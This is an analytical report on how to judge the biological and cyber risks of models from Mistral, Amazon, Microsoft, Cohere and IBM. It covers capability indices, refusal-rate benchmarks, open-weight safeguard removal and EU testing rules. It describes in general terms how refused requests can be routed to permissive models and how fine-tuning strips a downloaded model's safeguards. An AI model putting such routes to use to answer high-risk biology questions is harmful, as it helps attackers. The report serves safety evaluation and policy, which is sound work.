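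Published test results can also be hard to interpret. Ho and Berg describe a trial in which Anthropic set the threshold for significant extra risk at five times the score people achieved with the internet alone. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic did not explain whether a score could go above 100%. Readers therefore could not work out what result would have counted as dangerous, even though Anthropic had disclosed more about its biological tests than any other developer in the review.

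## Can general capability scores stand in for the missing tests?

General capability scores can show that a model is well behind the leaders, and they usually predict its METR time horizon to within a factor of two. They are a weaker substitute for biological and cyber tests, because the link between general ability and those skills is less well documented. General scores are also missing for many of these models. In September 2026, the best-known public index had no score for any Cohere or IBM model, and its scores for Amazon and Microsoft dated from 2024.

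### The reasoning behind the substitution

A model that gets better at science, programming and following long instructions usually also gets better at troubleshooting a virology experiment or breaking into a computer, because these tasks draw on many of the same skills. If the link is close enough, a tester can estimate an untested model's hazardous abilities from those of tested models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks.

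Microsoft's framework relies on a version of this reasoning when it reserves deeper assessments for models that do well on general benchmarks.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A general capability index combines a model's results on many ordinary benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The main difficulty is that different models have results on different benchmarks, so a simple average would favor a model tested only on easy ones.

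Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a solution from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. For example, the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML only 0.08. A model with a capability of 142.5 should score about 35% on ARC-AGI and 44% on WeirdML. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to all the known results.

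Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two, so a score only has meaning in comparison with others. Each score has a 90% interval, which is wide for models with few or inconsistent results. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four usable benchmark scores.

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index applies the same method to tests related to biological risk, from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for lab machinery. Epoch has also built a Cyber ECI, which draws on many security benchmarks that the general index leaves out. A model can have separate general, biological and cyber scores, and the general score can stand in for the other two only if all three usually rise together.

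### How closely the scores move together

The published evidence for biology and cybersecurity consists mostly of charts. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* plots models' cyber abilities against their biological abilities, and uses the chart to argue that biology will follow the path cybersecurity has already taken. It gives no correlation coefficient, so readers can't work out how far a typical model departs from the trend. Epoch's and SecureBio's descriptions of their indices also don't include a correlation coefficient between general ability and either skill.

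The link with METR's time horizon is much better documented. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points appeared to roughly double a model's time horizon. In Epoch's published data, at least 27 models have both an ECI score from September 2026 and a METR time horizon from 2025 or earlier for a matching version. Across these, the correlation between the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon is about 0.94. On the best-fitting line, the time horizon doubles every 4.9 points, and 24 of the 27 models are within a factor of two of that line.

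The correlation of 0.94 overstates how precisely ECI scores predict time horizons, because the 27 models differ so widely in ability. They range from Qwen2-72B, with a time horizon of 2 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.5, with almost five hours, and any sensible measure of ability would separate those two. ECI is much less useful for predicting differences between models with nearly equal scores. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, so the correlation doesn't show whether ECI predicts biological knowledge in the same way.

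### Scores for the five developers

The table uses Epoch's data from September 1, 2026. The lag is the time between the release of the first model to reach a given score and the release of the developer's model. The range in brackets comes from the ends of the 90% interval.

| Developer | Highest-scoring model | ECI (90% interval) | First model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Medium 3.5, April 2026 | 142.5 (139.7 to 145.3) | OpenAI o1, December 2024 | 16 months (12 to 16) |
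| Microsoft | Phi-4, December 2024 | 131.0 (125.3 to 132.4) | OpenAI o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | 3 months (3 to 21) |
| Amazon | Nova Pro, December 2024 | 123.9 (111.1 to 126.6) | OpenAI GPT-4, March 2023 | 21 months (8 to 21) |
| Cohere | None listed | – | – | – |
| IBM | None listed | – | – | – |

Of the five companies, only Mistral has a recent score. Medium 3.5 was 20 points below Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in the data. It also trailed the best Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out eight days earlier and scored 151.0. Mistral's earlier models were closer to the leaders. Mistral Large 2 was less than four months behind in July 2024, and Medium 3 was about eight months behind in May 2025.

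Phi-4's three-month lag probably understates how far behind it was. It is a small model, yet it scored higher than every version of GPT-4o in the data. Epoch warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that there is some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. The interval is also wide enough that Phi-4 could have been almost two years behind.

The scores for Amazon and Microsoft are almost useless for judging those companies' current models. Ergo and MAI-Base-2 came out after Epoch collected the data, as did Mistral Large 4. Cohere's Command A+ was already available but had no score. Epoch says it focuses on models that could plausibly be at the frontier, so its index has some of the same gaps as the dangerous capability tests it might replace.

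Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists Large 4 at 26 on the firm's Intelligence Index, while Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53. The gap shows that Mistral's flagship was still far behind in general ability in autumn 2026. The Intelligence Index and ECI use different scales, so a score of 26 can't be converted into an ECI score or a lag in months.

Scores can also shift when Epoch adds new results, so a difference of one or two points between models means little. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3*, which appears to use newer data, gives that model a score of 133, about two points lower than in September, and gives the best model 173.

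### A worked estimate for Mistral Medium 3.5

METR has measured five models with an ECI within one point of Mistral Medium 3.5's score of 142.5.

| Model | ECI | Time horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 56 minutes | 29 to 93 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 142.0 | 31 minutes | 13 to 64 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | 75 minutes | 38 to 134 minutes |
| OpenAI o1 | 142.7 | 39 minutes | 18 to 84 minutes |
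| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 86 minutes | 45 to 147 minutes |

Time horizons grow by doubling, so the appropriate average is the geometric mean, about 54 minutes. The line through all 27 models also gives 54 minutes for a score of 142.5. Judging by how far those models scatter around the line, the 90% range for a new model is about 27 to 109 minutes. So the best estimate is that Mistral Medium 3.5 has a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes an expert about an hour, and the true task length for that success rate is probably between half an hour and two hours.

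That range assumes Mistral's Medium 3.5 resembles the models METR chose to test, most of which came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The eight open-weight models among the 27 had time horizons about 25% shorter, on average, than their ECI scores predicted. If Medium 3.5 resembles them, the estimate falls to about 40 minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol provides a rough check on the method at the top of the scale. It scored 161.1, which is 18.6 points more than Medium 3.5. If time horizons double every 5 points, Sol's should be about 13 times as long as Medium 3.5's, or nearly 12 hours. The lowest of METR's three estimates was about 11 hours, but METR considered none of the three robust, so the match may be partly luck.

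A similar estimate for virology is much weaker. SecureBio's announcement of its dashboard doesn't give scores for individual models, so the estimate relies on two results described earlier. Amazon's Nova Pro, with an ECI of 123.9, scored 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and GPT-5.5, with an ECI of 158.7, scored 52%. A straight line between them puts Mistral Medium 3.5 at about 35%, well above the expert average.

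Two points are too few to measure how much models scatter around the line, so this estimate has no meaningful error range. Amazon and SecureBio also ran their own tests, and SecureBio used an unreleased version of GPT-5.5 with its biological filters off. The estimate suggests that Medium 3.5 might outperform most virologists on the test, but confirming this would require running the test on the model.

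### Gemini 2.5 Pro and models with equal scores

The method can be far off, as it is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The June 2025 version had an ECI of 145.8, close to o4-mini's 146.4 and o3's 147.1. METR measured time horizons of 77 minutes for o4-mini and 91 minutes for o3, but only 39 minutes for Gemini. The line fitted to the 27 models predicts about 86 minutes for Gemini, more than twice the measured figure.

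Some of this difference could be measurement error, because METR's intervals for Gemini (19 to 70 minutes) and o3 (46 to 163 minutes) overlap. But the prediction errors also follow a pattern by developer. All nine Claude models among the 27 had longer time horizons than their ECI scores predicted. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes, compared with a prediction of about 155. A likely reason is that Anthropic has put particular effort into programming and long tasks, which are what METR measures.

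Mistral, Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and IBM have no measured models, so an analyst can't tell whether estimates for each company's models tend to be too high or too low. After METR had tested a few Claude models, an analyst could have adjusted the estimate for the next one. Even one measurement of a Mistral model would help in the same way.

### Models built for a particular field

Developers can also train a model for one field. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics but has a general score of 155. A reader who saw only the general score would underestimate the model's mathematical ability. The same could happen with cybersecurity or biology, where an underestimate would be more serious.

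Microsoft's security model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, is the clearest case among the five developers where Epoch's Cyber ECI would be a better guide than the general index. A model can qualify for a Cyber ECI without having a general score.

Mistral Large 4 is a general-purpose model, but Franzen lists cybersecurity among the areas that Mistral particularly emphasised. Its general score on Artificial Analysis's index is about half of GPT-6 Astra's, yet Mistral reports a Cybench result for it close to Claude Opus 4.7's. Estimating its Cybench result from the general score would probably have given a lower figure. But the similar Cybench results don't prove that Large 4 matches the leading models in cybersecurity. Under the ECI formula, any model whose capability is well above a benchmark's difficulty scores near 100%, so Cybench can no longer separate such models.

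Large 4's extra training also suggests that a developer can improve the skills that matter for a cyber test while barely changing the general score. Mistral reported better coding and cyber defence scores after the preview, but Artificial Analysis gives the preview a general score of 25 and the released model 26 at its high reasoning setting.

Biology has fewer examples among general-purpose models. Teran, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, names Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that have launched life sciences products. Microsoft has released EvoDiff, a research model that generates protein sequences, and IBM has released MAMMAL, a research model trained on data about proteins, small molecules and gene activity. Neither is a chatbot that could take the ECI's benchmarks, so general capability scores can't be used to assess them. Separate tests are needed to find out whether such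 tools add to biological risk.

### Elicitation and refusals

General scores depend on elicitation, just as dangerous capability scores do. GPT-6 Astra scores 53 on Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum reasoning setting and 46 at its lowest. People who build testing software also focus more on the leading developers' models, so a mid-tier model is more likely to be tested in a setup that suits it poorly and score too low.

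Errors in the other direction come from developers' own results, which companies can select to make a model look good. Epoch uses some of these results, but it reduces the effect by also running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

Refusals also make it harder to estimate biological scores from general ones. SecureBio notes that some newer models score lower on its Bio Capabilities Index than older models from the same family, because their developers have added safeguards that refuse risky questions. Suppose an untested Mistral model has the same general score as a Claude model that refuses many of the questions. The Claude model's biological score would underestimate the Mistral model's, even if both models had the same knowledge of biology, because Mistral's models refuse far less.

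### Which models need a direct test

A general score is most useful for ruling out that a model is among the most capable. The upper end of the estimate for Mistral Medium 3.5 is less than two hours, while METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours. That upper end would have to be too low by a factor of six for the two models to be equal, and the largest error among the 27 models was a little over a factor of two. METR could therefore skip Medium 3.5 with little risk of overlooking one of the world's most autonomous models.

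The same score can't rule out dangerous virology capabilities. The 35% estimate has an unknown error, so the model's actual result could be below the expert average or far above it. Running the Virology Capabilities Test would cost much less than a METR measurement.

Among the newest models, the case for a full set of tests is strongest for MAI-Base-2. If Microsoft's private comparison with OpenAI holds up, the finished version may not lag behind the leading models, so evaluators could not use a lag to infer its dangerous capabilities. MAI Cyber 2 Flash and Mistral Large 4 need direct cyber tests because their developers aimed for cyber capability, and those tests should be harder than Cybench. Ergo is much closer to the leading models in some kinds of coding than in very long tasks, so a single general score could hide a strength relevant to cyberattacks.

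Command A+ and IBM's Granite models are probably lower priorities, but that judgement is currently based on their size and reputation. Four usable benchmark results per model would be enough for an ECI score. If the scores were as low as expected, testers would have a documented reason to spend their time on other models.

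## Can a model that trails the leaders still be dangerous?

A trailing model can be dangerous if it can help with serious harm and does not refuse to, however far ahead the leaders are. Mistral Medium 3.5 has about the same general capability score as Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with extra protections in May 2025. The Mistral model refuses far fewer dangerous biology questions. But stronger open-weight models, mostly from China, also answer most of those questions, so for now a mid-tier model probably adds little biological risk unless it is unusually strong in a hazardous field.

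### Why a weaker model may add almost nothing

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. Someone planning an attack would presumably look for the most capable help available. If a leading model provides that help, a weaker one adds no marginal risk.

Weaker models also make more mistakes, and mistakes matter most in long tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the routes to the weapons that concern Anthropic as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive and prone to failure. If a task needs ten correct answers in a row, a model that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of completing it (0.8^10), while a model that is right 40% of the time has about a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.4^10). Halving the accuracy makes success about a thousand times less likely. Real people check their work and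 try again, so the true gap is smaller, but a modest lag in ability can still make a large difference.

Laboratory evidence gives this view some support. Marshall and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without help from the language models of mid-2025. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from the models. But many people in both groups failed to finish the whole procedure, which made an effect hard to detect, and those with a model's help seemed to do better on some steps. If the leading models of mid-2025 gave novices little help in the laboratory, a 2026 model of similar ability probably wouldn't give them much either.

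Even Anthropic, whose best models refuse the most, protects its weaker models less. In BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal benchmark, eight versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic concentrating protections on its most capable models.

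### Why an absolute level of ability matters

The leading companies refuse many dangerous requests and monitor their services for misuse, so an attacker who gets refused or fears being noticed may settle for a weaker model. The marginal risk argument overlooks this because it assumes that the attacker can use the best model. If the task requires a certain level of skill, a model one year behind the leaders will reach that level a year after they did and become useful to the attacker, even if the leaders have since moved further ahead.

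Developers' thresholds differ on this point. In its system card for Claude 4, Anthropic says it measures success relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. By that standard, a Mistral model that matched Claude Opus 4 would be as risky as Opus 4, even if ten other companies had already released similar models.

Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons instead compares a model with public research and tools. If those tools include other companies' public models, the threshold becomes harder to reach each time a competitor releases a stronger one. Amazon could then release a model in 2026 that it would have held back in 2024, even though the model would be just as useful to an attacker.

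A fixed baseline is better for judging whether a model can help someone cause serious harm, which a government needs to know if it wants to count the dangerous models in circulation. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether one more release makes the situation worse, and a moving baseline is better for judging that.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI added protections

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, under a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It had released all its earlier models under the less strict ASL-2. Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 when a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic added the protections because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4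 had this ability, though it had not established that it did.

The main evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error. The table shows the results next to the levels Anthropic had set for interpreting them.

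| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to internet only | 1.70 times | 2.53 times | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times |
| First long virology task | 55% | 83% | Below 50% rules out concern, above 80% confirms it |
| Second long virology task | 63.5% | 72% | Same as for the first task |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above the expert average | Above the expert average | Expert average of 22.1% |

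Opus 4's result in the planning trial was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable. But the groups were small, and Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to be reassuring. Some outside experts told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day under ASL-2.

OpenAI took a similar step on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a system could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached this threshold, but its earlier models had already been close, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to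 reach it.

OpenAI's test results for ChatGPT agent were mixed. The model scored below the median expert's 42% on questions about correcting laboratory procedures. But it scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts with doctorates, on questions about practical knowledge that people mostly pick up through experience. Seven outside specialists spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could help graduate students considerably, but also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

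OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way, again as a precaution. A mid-tier model that matches Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent is therefore at a level where two leading developers were no longer confident that ordinary protections were enough. Neither company had shown that a model at that level could enable an attack.

### How the mid-tier models compare

Nova Premier scored 30% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Nova 2 Lite scored 29%. Both scores are above the expert average of 22.1% but below the 43.8% that OpenAI's o3 scored when SecureBio and its partners published the test in April 2025.

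These scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes two forms. In the easier form, the model picks a single correct answer. OpenAI used an early version of this form and reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1. In the harder form, which SecureBio recommends, the model has to pick all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. o3 scored 44% on this form and o1 scored 35%. The experts' 22.1% also comes from it.

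If Amazon used the harder form, both Nova models were somewhat behind o1, released in December 2024. If it used the easier one, they were much further behind, and the comparison with experts makes them look better than they are. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on another version, which had 350 questions and a human average of 40%, and even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beat that average.

The same caution applies to ProtocolQA, the test on laboratory procedures. Nova 2 Lite scored 49%, while the median expert in OpenAI's test scored 42%. But OpenAI had removed the multiple-choice options, so its models and experts had to write their own answers. The two scores are comparable only if Amazon also removed the options.

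Scoring above the expert average on a virology test is also weak evidence that a model needs extra protection. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this before Opus 4 existed, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2. Anthropic now considers the test saturated, meaning models score too well for it to distinguish safe models from worrying ones. Nova's virology scores show real knowledge, but they don't show that either model is at the level of Opus 4.

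The stronger warning sign for Amazon is the radiological result from its work with Nemesys, in which people planned better with an AI model than with a search engine. A model can therefore trail the leaders and still provide uplift. The study didn't compare the model with other AI models, so it can't show how much of that uplift was already available elsewhere.

For Mistral, the best available comparison combines Epoch AI's general capability scores with BioTIER's refusal rates, which Marshall and colleagues measured between April and July 2026.

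| Model | Released | General capability score | High-risk biological prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 142.3 | 28.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | About 10% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | Just over 90% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 73.1% |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Below 30% |

Mistral Medium 3.5's general capability score falls between those of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ordinary protections, and Claude Opus 4, which it released under stricter ones. The two Claude models are less than a point apart, so a general score can't show whether the Mistral model would need the stricter protections by Anthropic's standard. It is probably less capable than ChatGPT agent, to which OpenAI applied stricter protections, because o3, a model from the same family as ChatGPT agent, scored almost five points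 higher than Mistral Medium 3.5.

The difference in refusals is much clearer. Opus 4 and Mistral's Medium 3.5 have nearly the same general score, but Opus 4 refuses about nine in ten high-risk prompts, while Medium 3.5 refuses about one in ten. If their biological knowledge is also similar, Medium 3.5 is far more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo are newer, and their developers have had longer to catch up with the models of 2025. Neither model appears to have a published virology score, so the comparison can't yet include the models people are now downloading.

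### A calculation with refusals

An invented example shows how much refusals can matter. Suppose that someone has 100 dangerous questions and that

usable answers = questions × share answered × share of answers that are correct

Suppose a leading model answers only 10 of 100 dangerous questions and gets 80% of those right, so it produces 8 usable answers. A trailing model that answers 90 of the questions and gets 40% of those right produces 36, more than four times as many.

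A person with access to both models would get the leader's 8 answers and could take the 90 refused questions to the trailing model. If the two models' refusals are unrelated, that adds 90 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 32 usable answers. The trailing model adds so many because the leader refuses so often.

Suppose there is also a third model, with open weights, which also answers 90% of the questions and is right 60% of the time. It and the leader together give about 57 usable answers. They both refuse only 9 questions, and the trailing model adds about 3 usable answers to those. The trailing model's abilities and safeguards haven't changed, but most of its marginal contribution is gone.

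The example leaves out how wrong answers harm the attacker's plans. The trailing model gives 54 wrong answers along with its 36 right ones, while the leading model gives only 2 wrong answers. A novice may not be able to tell which answers are right, and 36 scattered correct answers may be of little use for a long task in which every step has to work. Refusals therefore determine which model is more dangerous only among models accurate enough to be useful.

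Real tests show similar effects. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 before its release, it found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its test sets. On the questions they answered, both models scored higher than GPT-5.5. Someone who looked only at total scores could have concluded that these two models knew less than GPT-5.5. The comparison is not exact, because the questions they answered may have been easier.

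Mistral Large 4, a mid-tier model, did well on a cybersecurity vulnerability task that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused. Because those two models refused, their greater ability helped neither attackers nor defenders on that task.

### What independent testers measured

Of the five developers, only Mistral and Amazon have named results in the independent refusal tests. Weidener and colleagues used Microsoft's Phi-4 and Cohere's Command R+ to help grade other models' answers in RefusalBench, but did not test either. IBM's models don't appear at all.

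BioTIER has the larger sample, with 398 high-risk prompts. SecureBio is a non-profit, although several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark's development. According to Marshall and colleagues, the funders did not help write the prompts or analyse the results. The benchmark covers Mistral but not Amazon.

RefusalBench covers both. Besides its main prompts, it includes 15 openly harmful requests that any well-protected model should refuse. Weidener and colleagues put each request to each model five times, for 75 trials per model.

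| Model | Refusals out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Four Claude models, each | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.6 | 75 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Super | 67 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 |

The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their main concern in the paper is that refusals interrupt legitimate research software. That gives them a reason to look for excessive refusals, but no obvious reason to make Amazon or Mistral look permissive. The small number of prompts is a bigger weakness. Repeating a request five times provides less evidence than making five different requests, so the published range of 0.2% to 7.2% for Mistral Large 3 understates the uncertainty. The gap between 1 refusal and 75 is still far too wide to be chance.

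Kimi K2.6 refused all of these requests but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's prompts, while Mistral's models did badly on both tests. The tests use different questions, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

Refusal rates also depend on the general instruction a business gives a model before customers use it. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative instructions on a subset of 36 prompts, some of them harmless. The refusal rates of the Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of Mistral Large 3, Nova Pro and DeepSeek R1 varied by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. Nova Pro and Mistral Large 3 must therefore have refused more than a quarter of the prompts under at least one instruction, so they can be more cautious than their usual results suggest.

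Mid-tier developers and open-weight models don't always have weak safeguards. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has open weights and still refused most of the harmful requests. On the public leaderboard, neither it nor the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra refused any of the harmless prompts. Amazon has resources comparable to Nvidia's, so the low figure for Nova Pro probably reflects Amazon's priorities at the time more than any technical obstacle.

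Businesses can also add a separate filter that checks requests before they reach the model. Mistral publishes one called Shieldstral. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a test of 73 biology tasks by the commercial company LatchBio, found that Shieldstral was poor at distinguishing threats from legitimate research.

### What changes when anyone can download the weights

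Many of the leading models' refusals come from filters on the company's service rather than the model itself. Wintermute (2026) tested AI agents on 107 biological research tasks, 46 of which concealed a hazard, and found that these filters caused most of the refusals. In RefusalBench, every Claude refusal of an openly harmful request came from such a filter. A downloaded model runs without the developer's filters, so its only safeguards come from its training, and users can remove those by training it further.

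Most of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections would stop working if the model's weights were public, because they depend on the company controlling access to the model. Anthropic checks requests and answers as they pass through its service, reviews past traffic for signs of misuse, and pays outsiders who report weaknesses so that it can fix them. It also lets vetted organisations work with fewer restrictions.

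Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include measures against theft of a model's weights. The company says it uses more than 100 security controls to protect them, because someone who obtained the weights could use the model without its other protections. A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone that access. If Anthropic's judgement about Opus 4 was right, a model with the same biological ability should not be available for download, whichever company made it.

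A hosted model can also become safer after its release, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when Google added filters to its service. A developer can't add filters to copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. If it discovers a problem, it can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch to it or delete the old one.

A downloaded model can also become more capable after release. OpenAI warns that its test results are a lower limit, because better prompting, further training or different software around the model could bring out more ability. Tests before release therefore have to leave a margin for later improvements by other people. A company can retest a hosted model and tighten its safeguards, but it can't do the same for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

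Removing the safeguards from Mistral's models would change little in biology, because the models already answer about 90% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts. It could have a larger effect on Large 4 in cybersecurity, where Mistral reports that the model refuses nearly all malicious requests.

Removing the most dangerous biological information from the training data, as Marshall and colleagues recommend, is a longer-lasting safeguard. Users can't recover knowledge that the model never learned, although they could try to teach it from other sources. For Mistral, Cohere, Amazon and IBM, which all publish weights, this would be more useful than training a model to refuse.

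### Stronger open models are already available

Someone who wants a model without safeguards doesn't need one from Mistral or Amazon. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher in general ability than GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as having "High" capability in biology less than a year earlier. SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open ones. It concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available.

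Marshall and colleagues counted how many of BioTIER's 398 high-risk prompts a person could get answered by trying several models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379. Adding five more models raised the total to 388, and all 52 models refused the remaining 10. Mistral's three models can therefore have added at most 9 answers to DeepSeek-V3.1's total, or about 2% of the prompts.

The count doesn't measure quality, so a Mistral model might give better answers than DeepSeek-V3.1 to the same questions. But Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are newer, and both refused fewer than 30% of the prompts. A Mistral or Amazon model would matter only if its biological answers were better than those of the strongest permissive open model, and the general scores give no reason to expect that.

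Permissive models make a difference as a group, even though each adds almost nothing when the others are available. In July 2026, four leading closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI together answered only about 60% of the high-risk prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total. Adding the permissive models raises the figure to 97.5%.

The main weakness of the marginal risk argument as a guide to policy is that every developer can use it. Mistral, Moonshot and DeepSeek can each point to the others' models. If every developer reasons this way, none has a reason to add safeguards, even though together they make dangerous help much easier to get. Marshall and colleagues propose a shared minimum standard for this reason. A user who is refused by one model has reason to try another unless all the capable ones refuse the same requests.

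A shared standard would come too late for weights that are already public. Kimi K2.6 will remain available even if Moonshot's next model refuses every dangerous request, so a new Western model that is weaker than K2.6 in every hazardous field will add little risk now or later. This no longer holds when a new open-weight model is better than all earlier ones at something dangerous, because its release permanently increases the help people can get without safeguards.

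A model can raise the level of dangerous capability available from open models without having a leading general score. Among the five developers' open models, Mistral Large 4, which Mistral emphasised for cybersecurity, is the most likely to have done so. Testing this would require comparing it with the best Chinese open models on difficult attacks, with safeguards removed from all of them.

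## Do laws and agreements require outside testing of these developers?

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside testing. All five developers have signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers bring in independent evaluators for their most powerful models, those that pose what EU law calls systemic risk, though there are exemptions. In the United States, Illinois will require outside audits of large developers from 2028, but the law may not apply to any of the five. Voluntary agreements mostly let developers decide whether to use outside testers.

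### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They have to evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the Act allows their own staff to run the tests. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can try to persuade the European Commission that the model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of business users. Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these duties.

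Developers seldom publish the amount of computing they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. One method uses the hardware and the training time:

C = n × p × u × t

where C is the total number of operations, n is the number of chips, p is each chip's top speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed achieved in practice and t is the training time in seconds. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia chips in about two months, or 5.2 million seconds. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If Mistral used chips of that kind at 40% of their top speed, the total was about 8 × 10^24, just under the line. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast, which would give 2 × 10^25, or twice the line. Epoch AI's estimate for the much older Mistral Large 2 was also about 2 × 10^25, though it relied partly on guesses about the hardware.

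A second method uses the model's size to estimate how much training text a developer would need to reach a given total number of operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed for 10^25 operations | Tokens needed for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft MAI-Base-2 | 80 billion | 21 trillion | 208 trillion |
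| Amazon Ergo | 55 billion | 30 trillion | 303 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| Cohere Command A+ | 25 billion | 67 trillion | 667 trillion |
| IBM Granite 4.0 H-Small | 9 billion | 185 trillion | 1,852 trillion |

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, one of the larger totals published by then. If trained on that much text, MAI-Base-2 and Ergo would be over the EU's line, Large 4 would be barely over it, and Command A+ and Granite would be well below. These estimates leave out later stages of training, which the EU also counts. So Microsoft and Amazon probably have a model above the line, Mistral may have one, and Cohere and IBM probably don't.

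Developers also have more time to bring older models into line with the Act. The deadline is August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, including Mistral Large 2, Nova Premier and Phi-4.

### The Code's rule on outside evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories. Because the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, signing may currently make no difference to testing for IBM, and probably for Cohere.

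The safety chapter, published as *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers to consider four risks in every case: CBRN weapons, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Both the developer's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model for these risks. The independent evaluators must have expertise in the subject and must not depend on the developer financially or managerially. The developer has to give them suitable access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards when the test requires it. The chapter gives 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most tests. By comparison, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a well-known tester, a week with GPT-5.5.

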